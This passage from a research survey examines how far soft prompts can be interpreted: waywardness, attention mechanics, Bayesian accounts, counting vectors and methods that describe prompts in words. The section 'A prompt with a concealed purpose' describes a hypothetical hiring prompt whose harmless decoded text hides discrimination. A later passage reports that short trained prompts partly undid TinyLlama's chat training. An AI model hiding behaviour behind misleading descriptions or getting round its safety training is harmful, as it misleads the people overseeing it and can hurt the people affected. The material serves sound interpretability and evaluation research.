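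In another version of the prompt, one comma in the function turned into the word "terrible". Overlap fell to 95.7%, and accuracy was 52.0%. In a third version, the closing bracket had also become "This", and accuracy was 53.3%.

Some stray words in the decoded prompts seem related to the task. For SST-5, a prompt pulled towards a sentence about people who are not "passive sheep" decoded to "terrible sheep", and "terrible" is one of the words the model uses to label sentences. For AGNews, the word "Category" appeared in an instruction about combining two facts. Another version of that instruction decoded to text beginning "Write Messi in conclusion", and sport is one of the four news topics. Other stray words, such as "GoPro", have no obvious link to the task.

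The researchers note that an overlap above 94% usually means one wrong word and almost no meaningful difference from the chosen text. But that one word may be the only part of the decoding that is about the task. The researchers give only a few selected examples and don't report how often the stray words were labels. Still, the examples fit with Lester and colleagues' finding that class labels appeared near vectors that had started as random numbers. Looking for the word that doesn't belong could therefore teach a reader more than taking the sentence at face value, though there is no such clue when the decoding matches the chosen text exactly.

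### Whether a true description helps

If the text near a prompt were related to how the prompt works, it should be easier to train a good prompt close to an accurate definition of the task. To test this, the researchers wrote five accurate definitions for each task and repeated the experiment with them as the chosen texts. The table shows the relative loss of accuracy for each kind of text.

| Dataset | Instructions for other tasks | Random passages | True definitions |
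|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| SST-5 | 3.3% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| AGNews | 1.6% | −0.1% | 1.4% |
| Subj | 2.0% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| TREC | 3.3% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Mean | 2.2% | 0.6% | 1.6% |

Prompts that decoded to the true task definitions performed 1.6% worse on average, and those that decoded to the 62 irrelevant texts performed about 1.5% worse overall. The researchers took this as further evidence that soft prompts "don't relate to the task being solved".

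The numbers support a weaker conclusion. Subj accounts for more than half of the total performance drop for true definitions. On the other four datasets, true definitions lowered performance by about 1.0% on average, compared with 1.4% for the irrelevant texts. On all five datasets, instructions for other tasks lowered performance more than random passages did. Perhaps a prompt that stays close to another task's instructions is slightly harder to tune for its own task, although the two sets of texts may also differ in other ways.

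The comparison also leaves out any advantage the free prompts got from starting at a true definition. On AGNews, free prompts reached 91.8% when they started from true definitions and 88.1% from irrelevant texts, though some of that gap might come from differences in length. Averaged over the five datasets, prompts pulled towards true definitions scored 81.1%, and those pulled towards irrelevant texts scored 80.7%. A true description gave little or no overall benefit in GPT-2 Large, but that doesn't show that the nearby text has no effect.

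### Why one text has so many prompts behind it

Projection loses information because infinitely many soft prompts decode to the same text, and only one of them is the text's own sequence of token embeddings. This is easy to prove for Euclidean distance. Suppose the closest other token to "brief" is at a distance of *D*. Any vector less than *D*/2 from "brief" is more than *D*/2 from every other token, so it decodes to "brief". Every token therefore has a ball of vectors around it that decode to it, and some vectors outside the ball do too.

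The proof in *Prompt Waywardness* covers any true distance measure, but the researchers decoded their prompts with the dot product, which isn't one. Under the dot product, a token's region is a cone, because if a vector decodes to the token, so does any positive multiple of it. Tokens that can never rank first have no region. No soft prompt can decode to a text containing such a token, so the hypothesis is strictly false for that text. The high overlaps suggest this is rarely a problem for ordinary English in GPT-2.

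The second part of the explanation is that a deep network can turn small differences in its input into large differences in its output. Otherwise, the model could respond in the same way to all of the infinitely many vectors, and their number alone wouldn't explain the results. The paper cites theoretical work showing that networks become more expressive with respect to their inputs as they get deeper. A soft prompt enters before the first layer, so every layer can act on it.

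Training can change the model's behaviour a great deal while barely moving the prompt away from its text, because the prompt has so many free values. GPT-2 Large uses vectors of 1,280 numbers, so a prompt of 14 vectors has 17,920 free values. The distance penalty is the same for a step in any direction, but the task loss is much more sensitive to some directions than others. For small steps, moving in the most useful direction changes the loss by about √17,920, or 134, times as much as a typical random step of the same length, and training moves the prompt in such useful directions.

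The same freedom causes problems for training methods that reward prompts for both task performance and readability. A prompt can score well on both and still decode to readable text unrelated to its task.

### Possible and typical

These experiments show that good prompts exist close to misleading texts, but not that ordinary training often finds them. The researchers initialised each prompt at the misleading text and penalised it for moving away, and the overlap fell when they weakened the penalty. People don't normally train soft prompts this way unless they want a particular decoding.

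The strength of a decoded word as evidence of a prompt's task depends on how much more often the word turns up for that task than for another. To use made-up numbers, if "terrible" were among the nearest tokens for 60% of ordinary sentiment prompts and 2% of ordinary news prompts, finding it would multiply the odds in favour of sentiment by 30. Somebody could train a news prompt that decodes to "terrible", but that possibility hardly affects the odds unless somebody is likely to have done it. If the prompt's supplier chose the decoding, however, the word may be just as likely for either task, in which case it isn't evidence for either.

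Ordinary training seems to produce prompts that decode to mostly uninformative text. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, most vectors still decoded to the randomly chosen words they had started from. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* reports a small test of four trained prompts, each ten vectors long, on a 2-billion-parameter model. The model had to add or multiply a list of numbers without being given instructions, and it got between 86% and 100% of new examples exactly right. All 40 vectors had the same nearest token, a rare symbol from musical notation, with a cosine of about 0.8.

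A prompt can work while decoding to unrelated text even when nobody intends it. But if the text is a row of musical symbols, few people would mistake it for a description of arithmetic. A fluent but false description probably appears only if someone aims for it or starts the prompt from a written sentence. The latter could happen by accident. If a developer initialises a prompt with an instruction and then trains it to do something else, the vectors may still decode to the original instruction.

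Replacing trained vectors with their nearest text tokens sometimes preserves part of a prompt's benefit. The researchers also tried this in the same paper's object-finding experiments. On six of the eight datasets with usable scores, the replacements kept about a third of the trained prompt's improvement. On the other two, they did worse than no prompt. Across all eight, they kept about a quarter.

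The waywardness experiments stopped at 1.5 billion parameters, small by current standards, and later work on larger models bears on them only indirectly. Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a separate model to translate soft prompts for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into written instructions. Measured by overlap with the correct answers, outputs from the written instructions scored 0.22, compared with 0.70 for the soft prompts. So a larger model's soft prompts do contain some recoverable information about the task, even if nearest-token lookup misses it. But these prompts came from ordinary training, and it remains open whether such a translator would describe the real task of a prompt trained to decode to unrelated text. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* raises the possibility that soft prompts are not meaningfully interpretable as prompts at all.

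### When the words themselves mislead

Waywardness depends on a gap between a trained vector and its nearest word. Hard prompts have no such gap, but the meaning of their words can still be a poor guide to what the model does with them. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested this with more than 30 templates for judging whether one text follows from another. Some described the task properly. Others asked a misleading question, such as whether the text was sports news, or inserted an irrelevant sentence about boiling bonito flakes.

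The models tested had between 235 million and 175 billion parameters. With a few training examples, they learned just as fast from irrelevant templates as from proper ones. Results for misleading templates were mixed, and models generally did much worse when the template added no words. Since the examples also teach the task, these results can't show how well a model would follow the instruction alone.

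The tests without examples are more telling. T0++, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on a large collection of written prompts, scored 78% both with a template that asked whether the text was grammatical and with one of the proper templates. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would have answered yes every time and scored 52.7%. However, T0++ was the only model that did reliably better, without examples, on proper templates than on every other kind. This suggests the prompt's meaning had some influence on it, though less than a person would expect.

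The answer words had a larger effect than the instructions. When Webson and Pavlick swapped "yes" and "no", the median accuracy of one model after 32 examples fell by 22.2 points. Another model learned faster from a misleading template with "yes" and "no" as answers than from a correct one with "cat" and "dog". This may be related to the label words that appear in wayward prompts, since those words specify what the model must output.

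*Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that newer models respond more strongly to what an instruction means. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, Qwen3.5-27B answers about 95% correctly with normal prompts, but it gave wrong answers 92% of the time when told to pick the most incorrect answer. Under the same instruction, Llama-3.2-1B gave wrong answers 58% of the time, which is within the range of its error rates with normal prompts. So a misleading instruction can now greatly change a larger model's behaviour, whereas T0++ carried on with the original task.

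Irrelevant text can still help. Batorski and colleagues had a language model write prompts about rituals, personas and other unrelated subjects, and rejected any that contained words connected with the task. They kept the most accurate prompts, generated variations on them and repeated the process three times. With the resulting prompts, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% accuracy over seven benchmarks, compared with 68.0% for prompts from an optimiser that used information about the task and 60.1% for the best of seven general-purpose prompts. On three smaller models, the unrelated prompts came within about a percentage point of the best alternative.

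This is a milder effect than the one Webson and Pavlick found, because the benchmark question still specifies the task and the added prompts are unrelated to it but don't contradict it. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, prompts made of gibberish plus a few words about the answer format did about as well as the fluent ones for Qwen3.5-27B (55.2% and 54.4%). Much of the benefit may come from the format instructions. The prompts also transferred poorly between models. One that brought OLMo-3-7B to 89.7% on school mathematics problems brought Qwen3.5-0.8B to only 37.8%, compared with 53.2% for a prompt found for Qwen3.5-0.8B.

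These results show that even a perfect translation of a soft prompt into words would explain the prompt only if the model's behavior matched the meaning of those words. Checking this requires running the model.

### A prompt with a concealed purpose

*Prompt Waywardness* describes how decoded text could hide harmful behaviour. Suppose a company sells a soft prompt for ranking job applications that marks down applicants from a minority group, either by design or without the company's knowledge. To reassure customers, the company shows them the decoded text, which is a harmless description of the ranking task. The customers test the prompt on some applications, but none come from the affected group, so they see nothing wrong. The decoded text is then worse than no explanation, because it gives customers a reason to stop checking.

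The researchers didn't build such a prompt. Their prompts did ordinary classification tasks, and most of the decoded texts were plainly irrelevant. The customer could easily expose such a disguise by giving the model the decoded text in place of the vectors. A C++ function is unlikely to make a model grade film reviews, so the customer would soon discover that the text doesn't explain the prompt, but still wouldn't know what does.

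The job-application prompt would be harder to catch because its decoded text accurately describes most of what the prompt does. If the customer ran that text as an ordinary prompt, it might rank most applications much as the soft prompt does. The two would differ mainly on applications from the affected group, so the customer would still have to think of testing those.

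## How a learned vector acts inside the network

A soft prompt can affect the text around it only through attention, because attention is the only step in which one position in the input takes in information from another. Tracing the attention calculation shows how a vector can change what the model does without representing a word.

### One vector in one attention layer

In an attention layer, each position *i* gives a score to every position *j* that it can see. The score depends on the vectors at the two positions and on the layer's fixed weights. The layer turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1:

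*A*ᵢⱼ = exp(scoreᵢⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(scoreᵢᵣ).

It also multiplies the vector at each position by a fixed matrix to get a "value" *v*ⱼ. The output at position *i* is the weighted average of these values:

*t*ᵢ = Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ.

Real layers have several heads, each of which does this with its own weights.

Petrov and colleagues worked out what changes when one trained vector *s* stands in front of the text. The scores between text positions stay the same, because each depends only on the two positions involved. The denominator gains one extra term, for *s*. If *a*ᵢ is the share of attention that position *i* now gives to *s*, all the other weights shrink by the same factor:

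*A*′ᵢⱼ = (1 − *a*ᵢ) *A*ᵢⱼ,

and the output becomes

*t*′ᵢ = (1 − *a*ᵢ) *t*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ *v*ₛ.

Suppose a position attends to two words with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, which come from exponentiated scores of 7 and 3. If the trained vector's exponentiated score is 10, the total rises to 20, so the vector gets a weight of 0.5 and the words' weights fall to 0.35 and 0.15, still in a ratio of 7 to 3. If the words' values are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the output without the trained vector is (0.7, 0.3). If the trained vector's value is (2, −1), the output becomes (0.35, 0.15) + (1, −0.5) = (1.35, −0.35). Attention to the two words alone could not produce this output, because every weighted average of their values has entries between 0 and 1.

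In this layer, the trained vector determines how strongly it attracts attention and which direction it adds to the output. It does not need to resemble a word to do either. The direction is the same for every text, and the text affects only how much of it is added. Petrov and colleagues give the example that if "tomato" attends more to "salad" than to any other word in a sentence, no prefix can change that.

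The result is exact for one attention layer. Petrov and colleagues also found that it matched the output of one head in LLaMA's first layer on one sentence. But in later layers, the text's own vectors have already changed, so the prompt's influence is harder to describe.

### Several vectors and several layers

With several trained vectors, each position adds a mix of their directions, and the mix can vary with the text. Petrov and colleagues found that this variation was limited in a ten-position prefix trained for GPT-2 to classify emotions. In the first layer, the split of attention among the prefix positions hardly changed from one input to another, so the prefix added nearly the same direction every time. In the third layer, attention to three of the positions varied a good deal. The researchers suspect that training a vector to attract attention conflicts with training it to add a useful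 direction.

Zhang and colleagues studied a 256-vector maths prompt for GPT-OSS, a 20-billion-parameter model. They blocked some tokens from attending to the prompt and measured how much of its effect on the next-token probabilities remained. The prompt kept 80% of its effect when only the answer tokens could attend to it, and 33% when only the input tokens could. The prompt therefore acts mainly while the model is writing its answer, and less by changing how the model reads the question.

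The researchers then gave every answer token the same average contribution from the prompt at layer 5, and the 80% fell to 28%. Different tokens must have been receiving contributions that differed in size or direction. This result comes from a single prompt and has no confidence intervals, but it suggests that a long prompt in a larger model can do more than add one constant.

Even when a prompt adds a constant direction, its effects can vary in later layers. The next layer computes its attention scores from vectors that the prompt has already shifted, so the scores shift too. If we ignore the other parts of the network, the new score between two positions includes the old score, scaled down, plus terms that each combine the added direction with only one of the positions. For instance, the added direction might raise the score of every negation, so that the whole sentence attends more to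 "not". The prompt still can't change the layer's rule for matching pairs of tokens, but retraining the weights can. The multi-layer perceptrons between attention layers can also respond to the same shift differently at different tokens.

### Old skills and new ones

If a prompt can't change the rule for pairing tokens, it should be good at bringing out skills the model already has and poor at teaching new ones. Petrov and colleagues tested this on small transformers. They trained a model with one layer and one head to sort ten digits into ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. Retraining all its weights to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy, while training a one-vector prefix for the same task gave 0%. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix couldn't reverse that.

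Another model was trained on four tasks in equal proportion: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each digit and adding two to each digit. Nothing in the input showed which task to do, so the model got each one right about a quarter of the time. A one-vector prefix raised accuracy to between 90% and 98% on whichever task the researchers chose. The researchers think the attention block works on all four tasks at once, and the added direction makes the next step select one of the results.

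Prefixes could also combine skills. After training on the same four tasks, a deeper model with a 12-vector prefix reached 93% on a task it had never seen, sorting and then adding one. It reached only 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times it occurred. LoRA, which adds a small trained correction to the model's weights, reached 92% on this counting task with as many trained values as the prefix had, so the number of trained values wasn't the obstacle.

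The division between old and new skills isn't always clear. In further experiments, prefixes of 100 vectors reached about 50% on a related task that also requires counting how often digits occur. Petrov and colleagues found this surprising and suggest that combining old skills may not fully explain which tasks a prefix can learn. They also leave open how far the limits apply to large models.

Zhang and colleagues trained soft prompts to imitate expert models in 23 settings, covering maths, coding and multi-step agent tasks. In 22 of them, the prompt recovered at least 90% of what the expert had gained from reinforcement learning. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, a soft prompt raised Qwen3-32B's score from 24.9% to 45.7%, compared with 44.1% for the expert. The researchers picked the best version of each prompt using the same benchmarks, so the scores are somewhat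 inflated. Either reinforcement learning had mostly brought out skills that the starting models already had, or prompts can do more in models of this size than in toy models.

Theory also gives a reason not to treat the limits as universal. Petrov and colleagues designed a transformer in which one trained vector works as a lookup table. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, and the model should map token 1 to token 3, 2 to 1, 3 to 4 and 4 to 2. The trained vector is (3/4, 1/4, 4/4, 2/4). If the user enters token 2, attention adds this vector to one with a 1 in second place and zeros elsewhere. The next step subtracts 1 from every entry and sets negative results to zero. Only the 1/4 in second place is left, and the network decodes it as token 1. Four hard tokens could select at most four behaviours, but trained vectors can select any of the 4⁴ = 256 possible tables without changing the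 attention pattern.

In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) proved that a prefix on a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function. For functions from one sequence to another, the transformer needs a depth proportional to the sequence length. The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that ordinary pretraining produces them. The failures in the toy experiments therefore reflect the weights those models had learned, not a limit on every frozen transformer.

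### A prompt as evidence

Genewein and colleagues explain prompting in terms of what the model has learned to infer. A network that trains on sequences from many different tasks learns to work out from the sequence so far which task it is facing. Ideally, it becomes a Bayesian predictor:

P(next | so far) = Σ P(next | task) × P(task | so far), summed over tasks.

On this view, a prompt is evidence that makes some tasks more likely and others less likely, without changing the model's weights.

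Their coin-flip experiments compare this theory with exact calculations. In these experiments, six trained vectors beat every sequence of six real flips. If all coin biases are equally likely beforehand, the ideal predicted probability of heads after *n* flips with *k* heads is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After six flips with one head, one more head raises this probability from 0.25 to 0.33. After 100 flips with 20 heads, one more head raises it only from 0.206 to 0.214. A good prefix for a coin with a bias of 0.2 has to make the network's prediction similarly stable, and six real flips provide too little evidence for that.

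The researchers tried this with a one-layer transformer and with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads its input one step at a time. They trained each prefix on sequences of 50 flips, repeated the training ten times and tested on 2,048 sequences of 200 flips. With six trained vectors of 128 numbers each at the embedding layer, both networks predicted the first 50 flips as well as a predictor that knew the coin's bias, and later flips only slightly worse. Prefixes of six pairs of numbers, fed in where the network normally receives heads or tails, did not match that predictor, so the extra freedom of the embedding layer seems to have mattered.

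The Bayesian theory also predicts a case where prompting fails. Suppose each sequence comes from one of two coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. The ideal predictor starts at 0.5 and moves quickly towards one of the two values. A series of flips can't prompt a network trained on coins of every bias to do this, because it always leaves the network with a belief that has a single peak, while the ideal predictor starts with two. Soft prompts improved the network's predictions but didn't make them optimal, even with 25 vectors. Retraining all the weights did work. The theory doesn't strictly cover soft prompts, since they aren't sequences of flips, but its prediction held for them here.

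The same researchers' results with untrained networks are harder to explain this way. A transformer with random weights has learned nothing about coins, so it has no learned prior for a prompt to update and no skill to bring out. Yet soft prompts made such a network predict nearly as well as the ideal predictor, both for the two-coin mixture and for coins of every bias. No other kind of prefix worked. Predictions got worse quickly beyond the 50 flips used to train the prompts, and an untrained LSTM hardly improved.

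Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, show one way this is possible. They construct soft prompts that make a single attention layer with random weights carry out kernel regression, a classical method that stores examples and predicts a weighted average of their answers, giving more weight to examples closer to the new input. Attention also computes a weighted average, so the prompt vectors can serve as the stored examples. The construction can approximate a broad class of smooth functions, with a trade-off between the number of vectors, their length and the width of the network. Hsu and Lai calculate their prompts directly, so their result doesn't show that the prompts Genewein and colleagues found by training work the same way.

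### An instruction or a control input

Anyone interpreting a soft prompt needs to distinguish two accounts of what it is. On the instruction account, the vectors act like a wordless version of a request the model can already follow, such as "answer briefly". *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* takes this view, arguing that the vectors lie in the model's own representation space, so the model should be able to describe their meaning in words. On the control-input account, the vectors are settings found by trial and error that drive the network into states no text would reach. The lookup table is an extreme example, because its four numbers completely determine the model's behaviour but are meaningless without the weights that decode them.

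| | Instruction | Control input |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The right words produce most of the prompt's effect | Words may name the behaviour but don't produce it |
| Transfer | The same words work on other models | The effect depends on one particular network |
| Internal states | Similar to those that a written request produces | Unlike those that text produces |

Zhang and colleagues tested the first of these predictions on their maths prompt. The prompt made the model more likely to write "But", "Check" and question marks, and less likely to write "So" and "Thus". In other words, the model questioned its intermediate results more often, as the expert did. The researchers then replaced the vectors with a written instruction to question and check each result before moving on. The soft prompt had closed 86.8% of the gap to the expert's next-token probabilities. The written instruction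 closed 2.1%, a longer version closed 1.6%, and raising the model's reasoning-effort setting closed none of it.

They conclude that a soft prompt doesn't learn a message that can be put into words. That goes further than the evidence, because they tried only two instructions about checking, both written by hand. Their measure compares probabilities token by token, so a model that checked its work just as carefully in a different style would score badly. They also don't report how many problems the model solved with the instructions. The result still shows that a reasonable description of what a soft prompt does can work very badly in its place.

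Zhang and colleagues note that their prompts have to be retrained for each new model. Both accounts predict this, because different models arrange their embeddings differently. Testing whether a written version of the prompt works on other models would help distinguish the accounts. Even if the vectors themselves transferred between two closely related models, the reason might be that the networks share internal mechanisms. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether soft prompts can transfer at all.

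Internal states provide more direct evidence. The coin-flip prompts put networks into states that no six flips could produce, and the sparse-autoencoder measurements on Gemma's conciseness prompt also pointed to unusual states. But a prompt can have an ordinary meaning and still produce unusual states. The coin prompt amounts to "the bias is 0.2, and you can be sure of it", which a long enough series of real flips would also convey. Similarly, a wayward prompt, whose nearest tokens are unrelated to its task, might still be equivalent to some other sentence.

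Both accounts can be true of the same prompt. Suppose the word "briefly" adds the direction (1, 0) at some layer, and a trained vector adds (3, 2). The vector has three times the word's effect in the first direction, and also has an effect in the second, where the word has none. "Answer briefly" would then be a correct but incomplete description of the vector, and replacing the vector with those words would reproduce only some of its effect. The share that words can reproduce may also change from layer to layer, because later layers can turn an unusual early state into an ordinary one. It is therefore useful to measure how much of a given prompt's effect words can reproduce, and on which inputs.

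### Counting vectors instead of reading them

A soft prompt can be informative even if nobody can read it. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, counts how many trained vectors it takes to get a behaviour out of a model. The conditional distance of a behaviour is the smallest number of vectors *n* that brings the loss *L* down to a chosen threshold *T*:

C(M, D, T) = min { *n* : L(M, D, *n*) ≤ T },

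where M is the model and D is a set of examples of the behaviour. If no threshold suggests itself, Nordby looks for the point at which adding another vector no longer lowers the loss by a meaningful amount.

The experiments used small Pythia models. The table shows the loss on three tasks. The first two used a 410-million-parameter model, and the third, chess, used a 160-million-parameter model.

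| Vectors | Repeat a 1-token string | Repeat a 9-token string | Predict chess moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8 | 15.5 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.158 | 2.82 | 1.66 |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.557 | 1.20 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.002 | 1.01 |
| 1,024 | not tested | not tested | 0.91 |

One vector was nearly enough to make the model repeat a single token, while repeating a nine-token string took many more. Chess performance kept improving up to 1,024 vectors, but the model still struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suggests that the vectors were using many small mechanisms that helped with surface features such as the format of the moves, and that the model had no significant ability to play.

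Nordby wants to find out how easily an input could bring out worrying behaviour in a model, including abilities it doesn't show when people ask for them. One experiment used TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model with a version adapted for chat. The chat version was slightly worse than the original at predicting ordinary web text, with a loss of 2.334 compared with 2.310. Adding four trained vectors lowered the chat version's loss to 2.307. In sample conversations with a longer soft prompt, the model still behaved like a chat assistant but was much more willing to go along with questionable requests. The experiment showed that a short input could undo part of the chat training, and reaching this conclusion didn't require interpreting the vectors.

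The number of vectors needed is only a rough measure. Nordby ran everything on one graphics card and stopped most runs before the loss had settled. On the path-finding task, 16 vectors sometimes did better than 64. Zhang and colleagues' maths prompt also did worse with 512 vectors than with 256, recovering 51% of the expert's gain with 2 vectors, 74% with 8, 90% with 32, 93% with 256 and 88% with 512. They point out that prompt length doesn't measure information, because each vector holds thousands of continuous values. In the transformer that Petrov and colleagues designed, one vector is enough for any table of answers, so the number needed depends on how well a particular network can use what a vector contains.

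Petrov and colleagues suggest that if prefix tuning fails on a task, the model probably lacks one of the skills it needs. Poor training could also cause the failure, so it helps to try several prompt lengths and learning rates first. Success doesn't prove that the model learned the skills in pretraining, since soft prompts can get good predictions even from a transformer with random weights. Training the same number of vectors on an untrained copy of the model would show how much of the behaviour depends on pretraining.

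## Having a model describe a finished soft prompt

If a soft prompt works like a wordless instruction, the model that follows it may also be able to put it into words. Such a description can be a full sentence, and it doesn't depend on which tokens lie near the trained vectors. Researchers have tried three ways of getting one: copying the prompt's internal states into a question about the task, training a second model to translate prompts into text, and questioning the model while it applies the prompt to real examples.

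### Copying internal states into a question

The copying technique comes from *Patchscopes* (2024), a framework for reading a model's internal states by copying a state from one run into another, which is called patching. The researcher picks a prompt, position, model and layer for the source run and for the target run. The target model finishes its run with the copied state in place of its own, and the text it writes can reveal what the state contained. The framework also covers older tools such as the logit lens, which turns a state from a middle layer directly into next-token predictions.

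Ramati and colleagues adapted this to soft prompts in a method they call InSPEcT, short for Inspecting Soft Prompts by Eliciting Task descriptions. For a soft prompt of *n* vectors, it has four steps:

1. Run the model on the soft prompt alone and save the state at each of the *n* positions at some layer ℓ.
2. Write a target prompt that lists a few other tasks with their labels, followed by *n* placeholders, each the letter "x".
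3. Run the model on the target prompt, and at some layer ℓ\* replace the placeholders' states with the saved ones.
4. Let the model continue the text.

One target prompt lists three tasks, followed by seven placeholders. The tasks are sorting customer feedback (bug report, feature request, compliment), identifying an emotion (joy, sadness, anger, fear) and judging whether a sentence is correct (true, false). If the model treats the patched states as another task description, it should continue in the same format. For a soft prompt trained on film reviews, the model wrote "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative".

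In Llama models, each position can take in information only from earlier ones, so the states saved in step 1 are the same ones the prompt produces in normal use, whatever text follows it. ℓ determines how many layers process the vectors before they are copied, and ℓ\* determines how many process them afterwards. The two can differ. In one test, the researchers took states from layer 22 and inserted them at layer 8, so the information passed through 14 of the layers twice.

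### How good the descriptions are

The main experiments used the same five classification datasets as the waywardness study. For each dataset, the researchers trained 12 soft prompts, three each with 7, 14, 28 and 56 vectors, and saved copies at intervals during training. They read every copy with three target prompts. Ramati and colleagues' first version, released in October 2024, covered Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The 2025 version added Llama 3.1 70B.

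The descriptions received two scores. Class Rate is the share of the task's labels that appear in the description, so a description that mentions "positive" but not "negative" scores 0.5. ROUGE-1 measures word overlap with the closest of eight to ten reference descriptions, after removing common words such as "the". The best descriptions named every label and scored 0.8 to 0.9 on ROUGE-1.

Average scores on both measures rose with the soft prompt's accuracy and length. Ramati and colleagues suggest that length helps because a longer prompt packs fewer features into each vector. On Llama 3 8B, scores dipped slightly for the most accurate prompts, which the researchers attribute to the seven-vector prompts. The accuracy comparison includes copies of the same prompts from early and late in training, so it mainly shows that prompts become easier to describe as they train, and is weaker evidence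 that a good description indicates an accurate finished prompt.

Word overlap also tends to overstate how well a description matches its reference. Four graduate students rated 218 descriptions from 1 to 4 by how well they matched the references, and the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the overlap scores. But of the 36 descriptions with an overlap above 0.8, half got a rating of only 2, and four got the top rating.

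The example tasks in the target prompt are meant to set the format, but they could also supply content. To check this, the researchers patched some soft prompts into an empty target prompt and into the filler text "Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet". In the empty prompt, a 14-vector soft prompt for the AGNews news dataset produced a string of topics that included all four labels (world, business, technology and sports). The labels presumably came from the soft prompt, since there was nothing else about news in the input. The string also contained nine other topics, including fashion, travel and gaming. Class Rate doesn't penalise extra words, so this output would get a perfect score.

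Descriptions can also leave things out. For SST-5, they often listed only "good", "bad" and "neutral" out of the five grades. The researchers checked the predictions of prompts with such descriptions and found a real weakness at the extremes. The model answered "good" on 39.8% of reviews labelled "great" and "bad" on 50.1% of those labelled "terrible". But it still answered correctly on 55.4% of the "great" reviews and 43.1% of the "terrible" ones, using two labels that the description didn't mention.

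The researchers left TREC out of the published scores because both the prompts' accuracy and the descriptions were poor. TREC also gave the weakest results in the waywardness study. The reported averages therefore cover only the four datasets where the prompts were good enough to describe.

The researchers also gave a few accurate descriptions back to the model as ordinary prompts.

| Task | Description | Accuracy with soft prompt | Accuracy with description |
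|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | "World, Technology, Sports, Business, Entertainment" | 95% | 8.4% |
| SST-2 | "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive, negative, or neutral" | 90% | 75% |
| Subj | A sentence defining "subjective" | 96% | 62% |

Guessing among the four AGNews labels would score about 25%, so the model, which scored 8.4%, was probably writing something other than a label most of the time. The list contains the right topics but no instruction to pick one. Ramati and colleagues say that InSPEcT is meant for understanding a prompt, not replacing it, and that its descriptions don't always lead the model to answer with labels.

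### Asking about shortcuts

The researchers could ask the model a different question by changing the target prompt. For the ten soft prompts trained on SNLI, the sentence-pair dataset with known flaws, they dropped the example tasks and asked "What features are used for classifying each label in the following task", followed by the placeholders. Each soft prompt had 14 vectors, and they asked this at several points during eight passes through the training data.

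They then counted the shortcut words in the answers, meaning the five words most strongly tied to each label by SNLI's flaws. For comparison, they also counted the ten most common words in the answers and ten random ones. The shortcut words started becoming more common early in training, while both comparison groups became rarer.

The researchers tested the link between named words and over-predicted labels by measuring bias. If, for example, 65% of the sentence pairs containing "outside" are true entailments, meaning that one sentence follows from the other, and the model predicts entailment for 70% of them, the bias is 5 points. The researchers compared this bias for descriptions with and without the word, and a sign test put the probability of seeing such a difference by chance at about 3 in 100 billion.

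That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the comparison covers many words and training stages but only ten prompts, and successive copies of one prompt resemble each other. The shortcut words could also come from Llama's general knowledge. SNLI's flaws are well known and may be discussed in Llama's training data, so a prompt that merely identified the dataset could bring them up. Training prompts on a version of SNLI without the flaws would test this, since any shortcut words that still appeared would come from that knowledge.

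### Training a translator

InSPEcT relies on whatever ability the model already has to describe its own states. Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a model to do the job. Their translator receives the vectors of a soft prompt *P* as input and learns to write a matching text *t*. Training adjusts the translator's weights φ to

minimise over φ the sum of −log q(*t* | *P*; φ),

where *q* is the probability that the translator gives to the text. This is the ordinary training objective for a language model, except that the input is a soft prompt.

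The hard part is getting enough pairs, because each soft prompt in the training set must be trained on its own dataset. The researchers built two collections.

| | Label sets | General tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A language model wrote the labels and sentences | Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of language tasks |
| Number of tasks | 5,500 | 539 for training, 96 for testing |
| Examples per task | 500 | 500 |
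| Text to produce | The five labels | The written task instruction |

For each task, the researchers trained a soft prompt of 20 vectors on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then made a separate translator for each collection of tasks by fine-tuning a copy of the same model with LoRA. Using the same model makes sense because it can already respond to these vectors. With only 539 general tasks, the translator tended to overfit, so they added ten paraphrases of each instruction. This made its descriptions more useful as prompts, raising the word-overlap score between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.12 to 0.18.

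On label sets kept out of training, the translator found 80% of the correct labels. Its F1 score, which also penalises incorrect labels, was 0.68. For a prompt that sorted sentences about drums, pianos, violins, flutes and guitars, its output included all five instruments but also "harp, cello, banjo".

The extra instruments suggest that some of the correct labels may be guesses too. The labels in each training set were closely related by design, so a translator that detects "violin" and "flute" in the vectors can guess "piano" from its knowledge of instruments. An earlier translator, trained on sets of unrelated labels, found only 40% of the labels for SST-5, while the final one found 100%. The researchers attribute the improvement to more realistic training tasks, but better guessing would have the same effect.

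Some prompts that performed poorly still produced excellent descriptions. One prompt for sorting sentences into pity, empathy, compassion, mercy and sorrow was right only 41% of the time, yet the translator's description included all five labels. This doesn't fit the link between accuracy and description quality in the InSPEcT results. Kongsomjit and colleagues suggest that the prompt contains the right instructions but the model is too small to follow them. Labels may also be the easiest thing for a prompt to store. The input sentences don't list the possible answers, so training has to make the prompt elicit those five words before it can improve the choice among them.

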